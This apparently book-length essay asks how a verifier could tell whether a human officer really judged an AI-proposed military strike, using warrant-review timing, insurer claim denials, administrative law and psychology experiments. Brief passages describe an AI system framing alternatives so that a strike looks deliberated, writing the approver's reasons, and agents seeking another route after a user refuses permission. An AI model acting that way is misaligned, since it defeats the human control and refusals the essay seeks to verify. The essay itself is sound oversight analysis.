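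The officer would have had to read 1,500 words a minute to finish the 1,200-word proposal in 48 seconds. *Unwarranted Warrants?* (de Figueiredo, Hashimoto and Thorley, 2025), a study of how judges review search warrants, cites a meta-analysis which found that adults reading nonfiction silently in English average about 238 words a minute. At that speed, the officer would need just over five minutes to read the proposal and could read only about 190 words of it in 48 seconds.

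Some people read much faster. The highest speed the study assumes for judges is 650 words a minute, slightly faster than people can scan a page for particular words. Even then, the officer would have read 520 words, less than half the proposal. Faster skimming is possible, but it reduces comprehension, especially of technical information and small details such as a line about families in a basement.

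The operating state controls the clock that recorded the opening, but it has a motive to overstate the interval and little motive to understate it. An entry of 48 seconds is therefore easier to believe than one of ten minutes. The interval is also an upper limit on reading time, since it includes any time the officer spent waiting for the page to load or answering a colleague. The verifier can be fairly sure that the officer did not read the whole proposal between 14:02:19 and 14:03:07.

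### Search warrants in Utah

American judges make a similar decision when police ask to search a home or a phone. An officer submits a sworn statement, called an affidavit, and the judge must decide whether it shows probable cause, meaning good enough grounds for the search. In Utah, an electronic system alerts the judge on call and starts timing when the judge opens the affidavit. It stops when the judge either refuses the request and gives a reason, or approves it and sends back a warrant that the software has mostly filled in.

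De Figueiredo and colleagues obtained these times for almost every request from March 2017 to January 2020. As far as they know, no other state records when a judge first opens the document.

| Outcome | Reviews | Fastest tenth finished within | Median time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approved | 29,817 | 0:57 | 2:50 |
| Refused | 2,195 | 2:33 | 6:54 |
| Withdrawn by police | 1,453 | 0:30 | 6:32 |
| All | 33,465 | 0:57 | 3:03 |

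The median approved affidavit was 979 words long, which would take an ordinary reader a little over four minutes. Judges may well read faster than that, so the researchers also compared review times with affidavit lengths. If judges read the affidavits in full, longer ones should generally take longer. The correlation between length and time was 0.069, which means length accounted for less than half of one percent of the variation in time. De Figueiredo told UConn Today, in *UConn Study of Warrant Reviews Exposes Need for Reform*, that this suggests judges are doing only "a perfunctory reading".

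The correlation is probably weaker evidence than it looks. A judge who opens an affidavit and then goes to dinner adds hours to the recorded time. The researchers dropped 17 reviews that lasted more than 60 hours but kept the rest, including an approval that took 43 hours, and a few such cases can hide a real relationship. When they controlled for the judge's background, the type of warrant, the district and the date, every ten extra words added about one second, or 600 words a minute, which is two and a half times the ordinary reading speed. So judges did spend longer on longer affidavits, but the extra time was less than they would have needed to read every extra word at an ordinary pace.

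Judges and lawyers who saw the early results suggested innocent explanations, and the researchers tested several of them:

- Drunk-driving cases are nearly identical and urgent, because the body breaks down the alcohol that the police want to measure. Their median approval time was 1:58. Without them, the median for the remaining approvals rose only from 2:50 to 3:11.
- Judges may skip standard wording. Subtracting the 188 words of the standard form left a median of 791, and a language model that picked out only the facts of each case left 465. The correlation between the length of the facts and the time was 0.066, no better than before.
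- Judges may have seen a near-copy of the affidavit already. Removing the near-copies lowered the median slightly, to about 2:39.
- Judges may only glance at a request that police have corrected and resubmitted. Counting only first submissions raised the median by three seconds.

The result for the facts alone is less damaging to the judges than the other results. An ordinary reader needs just under two minutes for 465 words, so a typical approval left enough time to read the facts once, but the fastest approvals did not. The researchers collected 1,863 approvals that took a minute or less, leaving out drunk-driving cases and resubmissions. The median time was 43 seconds and the median length of the facts was 438 words, which works out to about 610 words a minute for the facts alone.

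They then read 40 of these affidavits, chosen at random. In one, police wrote nearly 2,700 words of dense facts to justify entering at night without knocking, and the judge approved it in 46 seconds. In another, a judge took 39 seconds to approve a warrant that named no person or address and authorized police to seize "[a] rose gold iPhone with a clear case and broken screen protector". The mistake was probably harmless, but taken literally, the warrant covered any phone of that description. The short review time led the researchers to check the document, which showed that the judge had missed something.

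Nobody knows how long a proper review should take, so the researchers had no baseline for calling three minutes too short. The recorded times are upper limits, which strengthens the case that some reviews were hasty but makes the long ones hard to interpret. The state does not keep the text of refused requests, so the researchers could not determine why refusals took longer than approvals. The refused affidavits may have been longer or harder, or judges may have needed time to write down a reason. The researchers think judges open a file expecting to approve it and slow down only when something looks wrong. The share of requests that judges refuse is separate evidence, and is also hard to interpret.

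The haste predates electronic systems. In a study published in 1985, observers timed 84 warrant proceedings and found a median length of two minutes and 12 seconds.

Extra time would not have prevented every bad warrant either. In 2020, police in Louisville, Kentucky, shot and killed Breonna Taylor during a raid on her home. According to reports that de Figueiredo and colleagues cite, the judge had signed five no-knock warrants within 12 minutes. They add that investigators later found the police had lied under oath to get the warrant. A judge who studied the affidavit for an hour might have noticed how thin it was, but it would still have contained the same false statements.

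### Denials by the thousand at Cigna

An outsider can sometimes calculate the maximum average time a person could have spent on each decision by counting the decisions made in a given period. ProPublica reported in 2023 that one doctor at the American health insurer Cigna had denied 121,000 claims in the first two months of 2022. Even if the doctor had done nothing else for 40 eight-hour days, each claim would have received less than ten seconds on average.

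Cigna's own documents show that its doctors used a system called PxDx to deny more than 300,000 claims over two months, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each, or about 100 hours in total. PxDx compares the code for a test or treatment with the code for the patient's diagnosis. When the codes don't match, a doctor signs the denials electronically in batches. "We literally click and submit," a former Cigna doctor told reporters, who learned that 50 denials took about ten seconds. Many American states require a doctor to review a claim before an insurer rejects it on medical grounds.

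Nick van Terheyden, a physician, received one of these denials for a $350 vitamin D test. The letter had a Cigna doctor's signature and described the test as not medically necessary. He appealed to an outside reviewer, who found the test medically necessary, and Cigna paid.

In a July 2023 press release, Cigna (2023) blamed "media misrepresentations". It said that PxDx covers only about 50 low-cost procedures, applies after the patient has had the treatment, and pays 94 percent of the claims it checks automatically. It also said that the software matches codes without using AI, and that doctors can resubmit denied claims with corrected codes. Becker's reported in *Cigna hits back on ProPublica report ‘riddled with factual errors’* that, according to the company, claims without a matching code go to a physician for individual review, at most 50 at a time.

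Cigna's reply is a reasonable argument that the denials were correct. If a published policy covers a test only for certain diagnoses, software can apply it faster and perhaps more consistently than a doctor. But the reply does not explain how a doctor can review a case individually in 1.2 seconds, and Alan Muney, the former Cigna executive whose team built the system, told ProPublica that no doctor or nurse reviewed these cases. The speed is strong evidence that the signing doctors did not consider each patient, but it is little help in estimating how many patients were entitled to payment.

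Patients sued in July 2023, alleging that Cigna had broken California law by denying claims without examining them individually. Judge Dale Drozd rejected some of their legal claims but allowed them to amend the complaint, according to Hilton's *California Judge gives Cigna a (partial) win in improper claim denial lawsuit*. In August 2026 the two sides proposed a schedule that would have them still filing motions in May 2027, according to their *Joint Stipulation and [Proposed] Order to Extend Deadlines* (2026). An earlier order had set the trial for November 30, 2027. Cigna has handed over nearly 2.1 million pages of documents, so a court may eventually have far better evidence of what the doctors did than their signatures provide.

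Cigna also timed doctors whose work required them to open files. *A Doctor at Cigna Said Her Bosses Pressured Her* (Rucker and Armstrong, 2024) describes the effect on Debby Day, who reviewed treatment requests there for nearly 15 years. She checked guidelines and medical records and cleared fewer cases than many colleagues. In one file, a nurse had listed the mother as the patient instead of her newborn, and Day corrected the mistake before it caused a denial. By her account, her bosses told her in late 2020 to work faster or risk losing her job. An army that times its officers to protect careful decisions could likewise use the figures to make them decide faster.

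### Twenty seconds in Gaza

The best-known claim about time spent on military approvals comes from an April 2024 article in the Israeli magazine +972. The journalist Yuval Abraham interviewed six Israeli intelligence officers about Lavender, an AI system that marked men in Gaza as suspected militants. One officer said he had spent about 20 seconds on each target before approving it, mostly to check that the person was male. The officers also gave an estimate that the system was wrong in about 10 percent of cases.

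The Israeli military replied that it did not use an AI system to identify terrorist operatives. It described Lavender as a database for cross-referencing intelligence and said its rules required analysts to examine each target independently. The two accounts are partly compatible, since the military described its rules and the officer described his practice, but they conflict over what the system was for. No public log resolves that conflict or shows whether analysts followed the rules.

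The 20 seconds are one anonymous officer's recollection, and people remember durations poorly. The Utah judges, though, probably overestimated their time. They were shocked to learn that any review took less than a minute, and the researchers suspect that nearly all judges overestimate how long they spend. If the officer's recollection is accurate, he had time to read about 80 words and could carry out the check he described. That check would catch an error if the system had marked a woman, but not if it had mistaken another man for a militant with the same name.

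### Good decisions made quickly

A state defending the officer's 48 seconds could argue that skilled people don't need long to decide. The psychologist Gary Klein interviewed experienced fire commanders in the 1980s and found that they seldom compared options. They usually recognized the kind of situation they were in and knew what to do. In *Sources of Power* (1998) he tells of a lieutenant whose crew was spraying water on a kitchen fire that would not die down. The lieutenant thought the room seemed too hot and too quiet, and he ordered everyone out. Moments later the floor collapsed, because the main fire was in the basement.

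The lieutenant, though, could feel the heat and notice the quiet, whereas the officer has to read the evidence. An experienced officer might recognize a sound proposal from its first 190 words, but could not know about a report of families further down without reading it. In 2009 Klein and Daniel Kahneman, a psychologist known for his work on errors of judgment, agreed that such intuition can be trusted only when situations follow regular patterns and the person has had enough practice and feedback to learn them. A fire commander soon sees whether the fire goes out, but officers who approve strikes may never learn who was in the building, so they could become faster over the years without becoming better. Utah's judges took about 13 seconds less per review for each year they had served, and de Figueiredo and colleagues could not tell whether the cause was skill or habit.

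The officer might also have studied the strike before opening the file. But if the AI system finished writing the proposal at 14:01, nobody could have read it before then, whatever they already knew about the building. An hour of work on the case beforehand should also have left traces, such as earlier drafts opened under the officer's name or calls to intelligence staff. The state holds those records, and if it produces none, the verifier has little reason to believe the officer did that work.

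Some emergencies leave little time to decide. The captain of the *Vincennes* had less than four minutes, and a crew facing an incoming missile may have seconds. Urgency can excuse a quick approval, but it does not help the officer understand the proposal. A claim of urgency can also be checked against the timeline. The aircraft was not due to strike until 14:10, so unless something else required an answer by 14:03, the officer could have taken several more minutes before signing. The rule could allow quick approvals in real emergencies if the officer records the reason for the hurry and somebody reviews it afterward.

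### How test researchers detect guessing

When a computer-based test doesn't affect students' grades, some of them click through it without reading the questions, which makes their scores meaningless. In *Response Time Effort* (2005), Steven Wise and Xiaojing Kong set a minimum plausible time for each question. The minimum was 3 seconds for questions under 200 characters, 10 seconds for those over 1,000 characters, and 5 seconds for the rest. They counted any faster answer as a rapid guess. A student's effort score was the share of questions on which the student took at least the minimum time.

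These thresholds are set low to catch only people who cannot have been trying, so they miss many who barely tried. A thousand characters is roughly 170 words, so a student who answers in 10 seconds would have had to read at about 1,000 words a minute. At that rate, the threshold for a 1,200-word proposal would be about 70 seconds, and the officer's 48 seconds would fall below it.

Test researchers can check their time thresholds because every question has a right answer. If students who answer in under 3 seconds are right about as often as chance would predict, they were probably guessing. Strike proposals have no known right answer, at least when the officer signs. An army could approximate this check by testing whether officers who sign quickly are more likely to miss errors planted in practice proposals, or to answer questions about the strike incorrectly.

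Exam questions are also new to the students, whereas an officer may have thought about a proposal beforehand. This makes a single fast approval weaker evidence than a single fast answer. Wise and Kong's measure adds up a student's behavior over a whole test, and a similar measure for officers would be more informative than any one entry. If an officer signs 200 proposals of different lengths in under a minute each, it is unlikely that the officer studied all of them beforehand.

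### Rules that set a minimum time

The two states could agree that no officer may sign until the proposal has been open for five minutes. De Figueiredo and colleagues considered a timer for judges and doubted that it would work. Police would certainly wait longer for an answer, but the judge might spend no more time reading.

An officer who has already decided can satisfy the rule in several ways:

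- Open the file, talk to a colleague, and sign when the button becomes active.
- Open six proposals at once, so that the same five minutes count for all of them.
- Read the first paragraph and leave the cursor moving so that the software does not register an absence.

The console can prevent two clocks from running at once, and it can stop the clock when nobody touches the controls, though stopping it would also penalize an officer who is sitting still and thinking. The verifier can check whether an officer's logged times fit within a shift. For example, 100 approvals of five minutes each would not fit into an eight-hour shift, which has only 480 minutes. Many approvals just after five minutes, at 5:01 and 5:02, would also suggest that officers were waiting to press the button, since people who are reading finish at different times.

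The rule also makes the recorded times weaker evidence of attention. An officer who spends six minutes on a proposal when there is no minimum has probably chosen to, which is mild evidence of attention, but six minutes is almost no evidence when everyone must spend at least five. The state would also lose its most useful warning sign, because 48-second approvals would disappear from the log whether or not officers had started to read the proposals.

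There is still a case for a minimum review time. It secures the time that meaningful human control requires, though it can't ensure that the officer uses that time to weigh the decision. A commander can't press an officer to sign within a minute if the console won't accept a signature for five, and someone in Day's position could not lose her job for taking the minimum. The rule should cover approvals only, so that an officer who sees children in the first image can refuse at once.

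The minimum time would have to increase with the length of the proposal, or an AI system could write 10,000 words for an officer who has five minutes. But a minimum based on length gives the operating state a reason to shorten its proposals. If the proposal for building 4417 were cut to 190 words, an officer could read it in 48 seconds at an ordinary speed. The log would then show that the officer had enough time to read the whole proposal, but the thousand words left out might include the report about the basement.

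## Alternatives considered and reasons given

An officer who reads every word of a proposal may still sign it without weighing the strike against the alternatives.

Suppose the AI system proposes striking building 4417 at 14:10 and generates four sensible alternatives: wait for the launcher to drive into the open, get a newer image, use a smaller weapon, or leave the launcher alone. The proposal lists two of them, each linked to a page of detail, and the officer opens one page for six seconds. If the state later reports that the officer "considered alternatives", it could mean the four options generated, the two listed or the one opened. The saved data, screen images and page log used to trace an intelligence report can also trace each option, but the officer compares the options mentally and may leave no record of doing so.

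Sometimes there is evidence that an officer considered alternatives. An officer who asks intelligence staff for a newer image, or moves the strike to a time when the street is empty, has almost certainly compared the proposal with something else. The absence of such a request or change is much weaker evidence that the officer made no comparison, because an officer who compared the options carefully and found the proposal sound would also sign it unchanged.

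Whoever writes the list can also influence which option the officer picks. If the system lists the strike beside two options that nobody would choose, such as bombing the whole block, the officer may open all three pages and pick the strike, and the log will look like a record of thorough deliberation. The verifier therefore has to check which sensible options the list left out, which requires some knowledge of the situation but not of what the officer was thinking.

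American judges have worked on a similar problem for almost a century. US law requires government agencies to deliberate before many kinds of decisions, and judges usually have to determine from documents alone whether an agency did so.

### A secretary and 10,000 pages

In 1933 the US Secretary of Agriculture, Henry Wallace, lowered the maximum fees that agents at the Kansas City stockyards could charge for buying and selling livestock. The statute allowed this only after a "full hearing". The agents sued, alleging that Wallace had neither heard nor read any of the evidence and knew the case only from talking to his staff. An assistant secretary had listened to the oral argument but had not made the decision. The order Wallace signed included the words "careful consideration of the entire record".

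The Supreme Court's *Morgan v. United States* (1936) held that the agents were entitled to prove their allegation and, if it was true, to have the order set aside. Chief Justice Hughes wrote, "The one who decides must hear." Assistants could take testimony and analyze it, but the official who decided had to "consider and appraise" the evidence. The sentence about careful consideration did not settle the matter, because if it did, officials could evade the statute "by mere assertion". Ticking a box labelled "I have considered the alternatives" on the officer's console would be an assertion of the same kind.

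Wallace then testified, and the Supreme Court's *Morgan v. United States* (1938) describes what he had done. The record held about 10,000 pages of testimony and more than 1,000 pages of statistics, all collected before he took office, and he dipped into it from time to time to get its drift. He took the agents' briefs and a transcript of the oral argument home and read them. He discussed the 180 findings that department staff had written, changed a few of the rates, and signed. Asked whether the decision was his own, he said it represented "my own independent reactions to the findings" of the staff.

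Few decision-makers have described their own deliberation as frankly as Wallace did, yet the justices had trouble classifying it. They first assumed he had understood the evidence well enough, and struck down the order because the agents never had a chance to see and answer the staff's findings. Five weeks later, when they refused to rehear the case, they said the same testimony showed that he had not based the findings on his own consideration of the evidence. An officer who skims the intelligence, reads an AI system's summary and adjusts the time of the strike is in much the same position as Wallace.

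Wallace set the fees for the disputed years again in 1939, and the agents again questioned him in court. They asked how he had studied the record and why he had disregarded a memo in which one of his own officials made points in their favor. This time the Supreme Court rejected such questioning, in *United States v. Morgan* (1941). Justice Frankfurter wrote that Wallace "should never have been subjected to this examination". He reasoned that Wallace's task resembled a judge's, and that questioning a judge in this way would be "destructive of judicial responsibility".

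The justices therefore had to infer from the written findings whether Wallace had weighed the evidence of changes in the market since 1933, and they disagreed. The majority noted that the findings discussed the changes, such as the arrival of more animals by truck in smaller loads, and concluded that he had "duly weighed them". Justice Owen Roberts, dissenting, pointed out that the new rates were identical to the old ones and that almost every cost figure was the same "even to the fourth decimal place". He thought Wallace had plainly not considered the changes.

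Roberts's clue would be useful to a verifier. If new intelligence arrives and the officer approves the revised proposal with the same weapon, aim point and time, the officer may not have weighed the new intelligence. But the majority's answer would also apply. The original plan may already have allowed for the new intelligence, just as Wallace's scale already charged more per animal for small loads.

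### Silence about airbags

Judges can more easily detect that a decision-maker failed to weigh an obvious alternative when the record never mentions it. In 1977 the US Department of Transportation ordered carmakers to install either airbags or automatic seat belts, starting with large cars in the 1982 model year. It expected airbags in 60 percent of new cars. By 1981 the manufacturers planned to put automatic belts in about 99 percent of them, mostly belts that passengers could detach and leave detached. The department's safety agency concluded that the rule would cost about $1 billion and might save few lives, and dropped the whole rule.

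In the Supreme Court's *Motor Vehicle Manufacturers Association v. State Farm* (1983), all nine justices agreed that the agency should have explained why it did not simply require airbags, which it still considered effective. "Not one sentence" of its statement discussed that option. The agency had to examine the relevant data and show a "rational connection between the facts found and the choice made". Lawyers for the carmakers offered reasons against an airbags-only rule, including problems in small cars and a hostile public. The justices refused to consider these reasons because the agency had not given them itself.

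The duty does not require an agency to discuss every imaginable option, and airbags were a special case because the existing rule already named them. *Responding to Alternatives*, a law review article, argues that judges have sometimes framed the duty too broadly. For strikes, the two states could list a few alternatives in the treaty, such as waiting, using a smaller weapon and not striking. A verifier could then check whether each record addressed them.

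A record that omits an option does not prove that nobody considered it. The agency's staff may have discussed an airbags-only rule at length in meetings. The judges count the omission against the agency anyway, which is reasonable because the agency could easily have written down its reasons. But an operating state could just as easily supply one sentence about each listed option, whether or not the officer had thought about any of them.

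### Late reasons and contrived reasons

Reasons are also less credible when they appear after someone has challenged the decision. In September 2017 Elaine Duke, the acting head of the Department of Homeland Security, ended DACA, a program that protected from deportation about 700,000 people who had come to the United States as children. Her stated reason was that the program was unlawful. Nine months later, after three courts had found flaws in that explanation, her successor, Kirstjen Nielsen, defended the decision in a memo that added further reasons, including a wish to send a message of firm enforcement.

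The Supreme Court's *DACA Decision* (2020) disregarded Nielsen's new reasons. She could expand on what Duke had said or make a new decision for her own reasons, but she could not add reasons to a decision Duke had already made. Agencies had long been barred from relying on explanations their lawyers thought of in court. The justices confirmed that the same limit applies to the officials themselves, since "the problem is the timing, not the speaker". The government objected that making the department decide again would be a useless formality. The majority replied that reasons given at the time are less likely to be positions adopted for a lawsuit, and that the public can respond to them.

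A treaty could easily adopt this rule by requiring the officer to type the reasons before signing and an outside service to timestamp them before the strike. Reasons first given after reports of a dead family would then count for very little. But a timestamp can show only that the reasons existed before the strike. The officer or a superior may have decided to strike and then looked for reasons.

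In March 2018 the Commerce Secretary, Wilbur Ross, announced that the 2020 census would ask whether people were citizens. He wrote in a memo that the Justice Department needed the data to enforce the Voting Rights Act, which protects minority voters. He also addressed the main alternative, the Census Bureau's proposal to rely on existing government records. Using records alone would have left the Bureau to estimate the citizenship of about 35 million people, compared with 13.8 million if the census also asked the question. Ross considered the Bureau's prediction that the question would reduce responses from noncitizen households by 5.1 percent, and explained why he found it inconclusive. In *Department of Commerce v. New York*, a Supreme Court majority found this part of his decision reasonable and reasonably explained.

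But the lawsuit also brought out more than 12,000 pages of internal documents. Ross had started working to add the question about a week after taking office, and nothing from that period mentioned voting rights. His policy director did not know why Ross wanted the question and saw his task as finding "the best rationale". He tried the Department of Homeland Security and an immigration office in the Justice Department without success. The Justice Department's civil rights staff showed interest only after Ross had personally contacted the attorney general, and Ross's staff and advisers contributed heavily to the letter that made the request. A different majority concluded that the voting rights reason "seems to have been contrived" and upheld the order sending the decision back to Ross's department. SCOTUSblog's *Department of Commerce v. New York* lists the vote as 5 to 4.

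Justice Thomas, in dissent, wrote that the Court had never struck down an agency's action solely because it doubted that an otherwise adequate reason was sincere. He argued that opponents of almost any decision can allege a hidden motive, and that the evidence showed at most that Ross also had other reasons. The majority agreed that unstated reasons are normal in politics but objected that the only stated reason did not seem to be one of the real ones.

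Ross's memo would have passed review if the judges had seen nothing else. Emails and drafts showed that its stated reason was not the real one, even though the lawyers never questioned Ross under oath. A verifier should therefore give more weight to an officer's working papers than to the final statement of reasons. But the judges in this case could order the government to complete its file, a power that a rival state generally lacks.

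### What judges gain and lose by reading the record

Since 1941 judges have generally looked at what an official wrote and had in the file, and have examined the official's thinking only after a strong showing of bad faith. They do this partly out of respect for other branches of government and partly for practical reasons. In 1936 the government warned of the "paralysis" of its tribunals if anyone who lost a case could make officials testify about how carefully they had considered it.

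Relying on the record helps a verifier too. Both sides can examine the same document, and neither depends on the memory or honesty of the person whose conduct is in question. Wallace was candid, but an officer who faces punishment for a careless approval has good reason not to be. Judges can also point to a specific omission, such as airbags, and tell the agency to deal with it. Officials who expect this have a reason to consider the alternatives before they act.

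The drawback is that a careless decision usually survives if its record is well written, and poor notes may cause a careful decision to be overturned. The 1936 rule that the decider must personally consider the evidence still stood after 1941, but outsiders had lost the most direct way to prove that someone had broken it. That loss matters less for an agency, because much of what the public needs is a sensible rule, whoever thought it through. It matters more under the treaty, because the two states agreed to require the officer's personal judgment.

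### Explaining a choice one did not make

Even sincere reasons may be poor evidence of how someone decided. In *Failure to Detect Mismatches Between Intention and Outcome in a Simple Decision Task* (2005), the psychologists Petter Johansson, Lars Hall and colleagues showed 120 people 15 pairs of photographs of women's faces and asked them to choose the more attractive face from each. After some choices, the experimenter handed people the photograph they had chosen and asked why they had chosen it. In three pairs, the experimenter used a card trick to hand over the rejected photograph instead.

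People noticed only about 13 percent of the swaps at the time. Counting those who said afterward that they had suspected something, the figure was no more than about 26 percent. Most swaps went unnoticed whether participants had two seconds, five seconds or unlimited time to look at each pair. The participants then explained choices they had not made. One said "I like earrings" about a woman who was wearing them, but had chosen a woman who was not. The researchers found no significant differences in detail, emotion or certainty between explanations of real and swapped choices. They named the effect choice blindness.

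Some participants may have noticed the swap and kept quiet out of politeness. The researchers checked for this with increasingly direct questions at the end. Of those who had reported nothing, 84 percent said they would notice such a trick in a future experiment, which suggests that most were not hiding anything.

Another fair objection is that a choice between two strangers' faces hardly matters to anyone. In 2012 Hall, Johansson and a colleague reported a similar trick using a paper survey of moral opinions, some about current political disputes. After 160 people had marked how far they agreed with each statement, a concealed slip reversed the meaning of two statements, and 69 percent of the participants accepted at least one reversal. Many then argued for the opposite of what they had marked minutes earlier. Still, marking a survey is very different from approving a strike, and an officer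 who had refused a strike would surely notice if the aircraft took off.

The experiments show that people can give convincing reasons that they did not use to choose. Ordinary reasons may still be accurate, as "I like earrings" may be when nobody has swapped the photographs. The two kinds of explanation look alike on paper, which makes the verifier's task difficult. The effect applies most directly to explanations given after a choice. If an investigator shows the officer a log entry weeks later, the officer might sincerely defend an option that the console had recorded by mistake.

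### Reasons written by software

Until recently, a written explanation that fitted the facts of a case was at least evidence that somebody had spent time on it. An AI system can now write one in seconds, with different wording for each case, and a person can sign it without reading it.

In 2025 two US federal judges, Julien Neals in New Jersey and Henry Wingate in Mississippi, withdrew rulings after lawyers pointed out serious errors. Neals's ruling contained invented quotations, and Wingate's named people who were not parties to the case. In October the judges told Senator Charles Grassley that their staff had used AI to help draft the rulings. An intern in Neals's office had used ChatGPT, and a law clerk in Wingate's had used Perplexity. Each judge said the draft had gone out before the usual checks. A judicial opinion is supposed to explain the judge's decision, but these went out under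 the judges' names with reasons nobody had properly checked.

A Chicago case was closer to the officer's situation because it concerned the use of force. In November 2025, Judge Sara Ellis ruled on the conduct of federal immigration agents there. She noted that a body camera had recorded an agent giving ChatGPT a short sentence and several images and asking it to write the narrative for a report. She thought this undermined the credibility of the agents' reports and might explain some of their inaccuracies.

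None of these texts was an approval written before an irreversible act, and the judges may well have thought about their cases. These examples came to light only because the text contained blunders or a camera was running. If an AI system wrote an accurate paragraph of reasons for every strike, the paragraphs would not show who had done the thinking. The system that proposed a strike could easily write the approver's reasons, because it would already have written the argument for the strike.

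The console could record typing so that a verifier could distinguish a pasted paragraph from one the officer wrote and revised, though an officer could still retype text from another screen. Short reasons in the officer's own words, naming the fact that mattered most and the best argument against the strike, are probably more useful than a polished page. They take less time to write, so the officer is less tempted to have a machine write them.

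### Judgment before the recommendation

The record can be more informative if the officer makes an initial choice before seeing the AI system's recommendation. The officer could look at the evidence, choose to strike, wait or refuse, and give a main reason. The console would then lock that entry and show the recommendation, and the officer would make the final decision.

Suppose an officer handles 200 proposals in this way, and the officer's first judgment differs from the system's recommendation in 30 of them, but the officer adopts the recommendation every time. The final decisions would look the same as those of someone who always followed the system without forming a view. The locked entries would show that the officer did form a view and gave it up in all 30 cases. The system may have been right each time, but an inquiry would know which cases to examine.

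There is some evidence that the order also affects how people decide. In *To Trust or to Think*, Zana Buçinca, Maja Malaya and Krzysztof Gajos (2021) tested designs that push people to think before accepting an AI's advice, including one that made them choose before seeing it. Among 199 participants, the designs reduced how often people accepted wrong advice, compared with showing the advice and an explanation. Participants gave their lowest ratings to the designs that helped most, so officers may not welcome them.

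Committing to a view can also make people stubborn. Riccardo Fogliato and colleagues (2022), in *Who Goes First?*, had 19 veterinary radiologists read X-rays with help from an AI system. Those who had to record a provisional reading first were less likely to agree with the AI, whether it was right or wrong, and less likely to ask for a colleague's opinion when they disagreed with it. Sticking to a first judgment is less dangerous when that judgment was to refuse a strike than when it was to carry one out, so the console could require a second opinion whenever the officer wanted to strike and the system advised against it.

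The method works only if the officer does not already know the AI system's recommendation. If the system sends only buildings it recommends striking, the officer can infer the recommendation when a file arrives. The queue would have to include buildings that the system had assessed and advised against, so that the officer would have a real question to answer. These would be ordinary cases, unlike the deliberately faulty proposals in a seeded test. The operating state would still control the console, and an outsider could not rule out that someone had told the officer the recommendation beforehand.

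### Equal effort for yes and no

An approval is weaker evidence of judgment when approving is the easier option. In November 2024 the *Guardian* drew on documents obtained by the campaign group Privacy International to report on a UK Home Office tool that recommends action in immigration cases. Officials had to explain in writing why they rejected a recommendation, but not why they accepted one. The Home Office described the tool as a rules-based system for prioritizing work and said that a person remained responsible for each decision.

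Asking officials to explain why they rejected a tool's advice can reveal faults in the tool, or officials who ignore sound advice. But if only rejections need an explanation, a busy official can avoid the extra work by agreeing. An auditor looking for bad advice that officials accepted will also have no explanations to read. Utah's warrant system similarly requires a reason only for refusals.

On the officer's console, "approve" and "refuse" could be buttons of the same size, with neither selected in advance, and each could require a reason of about the same length. Approving would then take no less effort than refusing, though tired officers might write equally empty sentences for both. A refusal should still take effect immediately, with the officer giving the reason afterward, while an approval should take effect only once the officer has given the reason.

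## Whether the approver could and would have refused

An approval is a choice only if the officer could have kept the aircraft away by refusing, and would have refused an unjustified strike. The log of an approved strike contains no direct evidence of either, because both concern a refusal that never happened.

### A strike that would have happened anyway

In *Alternate Possibilities and Moral Responsibility* (1969), the philosopher Harry Frankfurt argued against a principle that many philosophers had taken for granted, that people are responsible for an act only if they could have done otherwise. He imagined a man, Jones, who decides for his own reasons to do something. Jones does not know that another man, Black, is watching him and would make him do it, for example by manipulating his brain, if Jones were about to decide otherwise. Black never has to act. Jones could not have avoided doing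 what he did, but Frankfurt held him fully responsible because Black had no influence on his decision.

Suppose the operating state has programmed the aircraft to strike building 4417 at 14:10 whatever the officer answers, and the officer doesn't know this. The officer studies the proposal carefully, finds the strike justified and signs, and the aircraft strikes. It seems fair to hold the officer responsible, because the officer sincerely approved the strike and expected the approval to cause it. But the officer had no control over whether the aircraft would hit the building. The log would look the same if the strike had depended on the signature.

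Frankfurt's critics have made three main replies:

- Jones kept a small alternative, since he could at least have begun to decide differently, which is the sign that Black was watching for. John Martin Fischer named this a "flicker of freedom" and thought it too slight to make anyone responsible.
- Peter van Inwagen argued in 1978 that people are not responsible for a state of affairs that they could not have prevented. On his view, Jones may be responsible for the particular event he caused, but not for the fact that something of the kind happened.
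- David Widerker, Robert Kane and others asked how Black knows what Jones will decide. If an earlier sign guarantees the decision, then something has already determined it, and people who think that determinism rules out responsibility will not agree that Jones is responsible. If the sign guarantees nothing, Jones can still decide otherwise. Defenders of Frankfurt answered with cases in which the backup needs no sign, and the dispute continues.

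The strike avoids the problem of prediction because the software launches it at 14:10 whatever the officer decides. The officer also has a much larger alternative than a flicker of freedom. Black would have changed Jones's mind, whereas the state would let the officer refuse and then ignore the refusal. Van Inwagen's distinction fits the case well. The officer may be responsible for setting off this strike, but could not have prevented the building's destruction that afternoon.

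A treaty that reserves strikes for human decision is meant to let a person prevent a strike. Fischer, whose work with Ravizza is the basis for the tracking condition, distinguishes guidance control, in which an act comes from the person's own response to reasons, from regulative control, which includes the power to change the outcome. The officer had guidance control over the signing but no regulative control over the strike. Even if Frankfurt is right about responsibility, the state has broken the agreement, because no refusal could have saved the people in the building.

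The arrangement would also make the officer what Elish calls a moral crumple zone. If the strike on building 4417 kills families, the state can produce the officer's thoughtful, signed approval, even though a refusal would not have stopped the strike.

### Evidence that a refusal works

The most direct evidence is a record of real refusals and what happened after each one. The state would have to show that the aircraft did not strike and that nobody later resubmitted the same target under a new number for another officer to sign. Since the number can change, the state should track the building rather than the file. The refusals also need to include strikes that commanders badly wanted, because a state could honor every refusal on minor targets and override the few that mattered to it.

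If the aircraft strikes at 14:10 unless someone objects, the officer's silence counts as approval. An inspector could test for this by leaving a proposal unanswered in an exercise and seeing whether the aircraft holds. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (Ghanem, 2026) proposes similar drills for software that AI systems build and defend. The organization would rehearse stopping the system, log each rehearsal, and measure whether the stop takes effect before the harm would. In the officer's case, the stop would have to take effect in the seven minutes between signing and impact, when someone might still call the aircraft back.

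A refusal can also stop one action without stopping what the person objected to. *Let the Agent Do It?* describes this problem in AI agents, which may look for another route when a user denies them permission. This is often useful, as when an agent finishes a job without opening a private file, but it feels like overreach if the user objected to the job itself. Similarly, an officer who refuses to bomb building 4417 might receive a new proposal to hit it with a smaller weapon. That helps if the officer thought the bomb was too large, but it defeats the refusal if the officer thought families were inside. The console could let the officer specify whether a refusal covers the weapon, the time or the target, and then enforce that choice.

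How an organization treats people who refuse is harder to document. Personnel records could show whether officers who refuse lose promotions or shifts, though a commander's displeasure may leave no record. If officers have refused only twice in a year, there are too few cases to compare. If they have never refused, the state can truthfully report that it has punished nobody for refusing, but this is no evidence of how it would treat someone who did.

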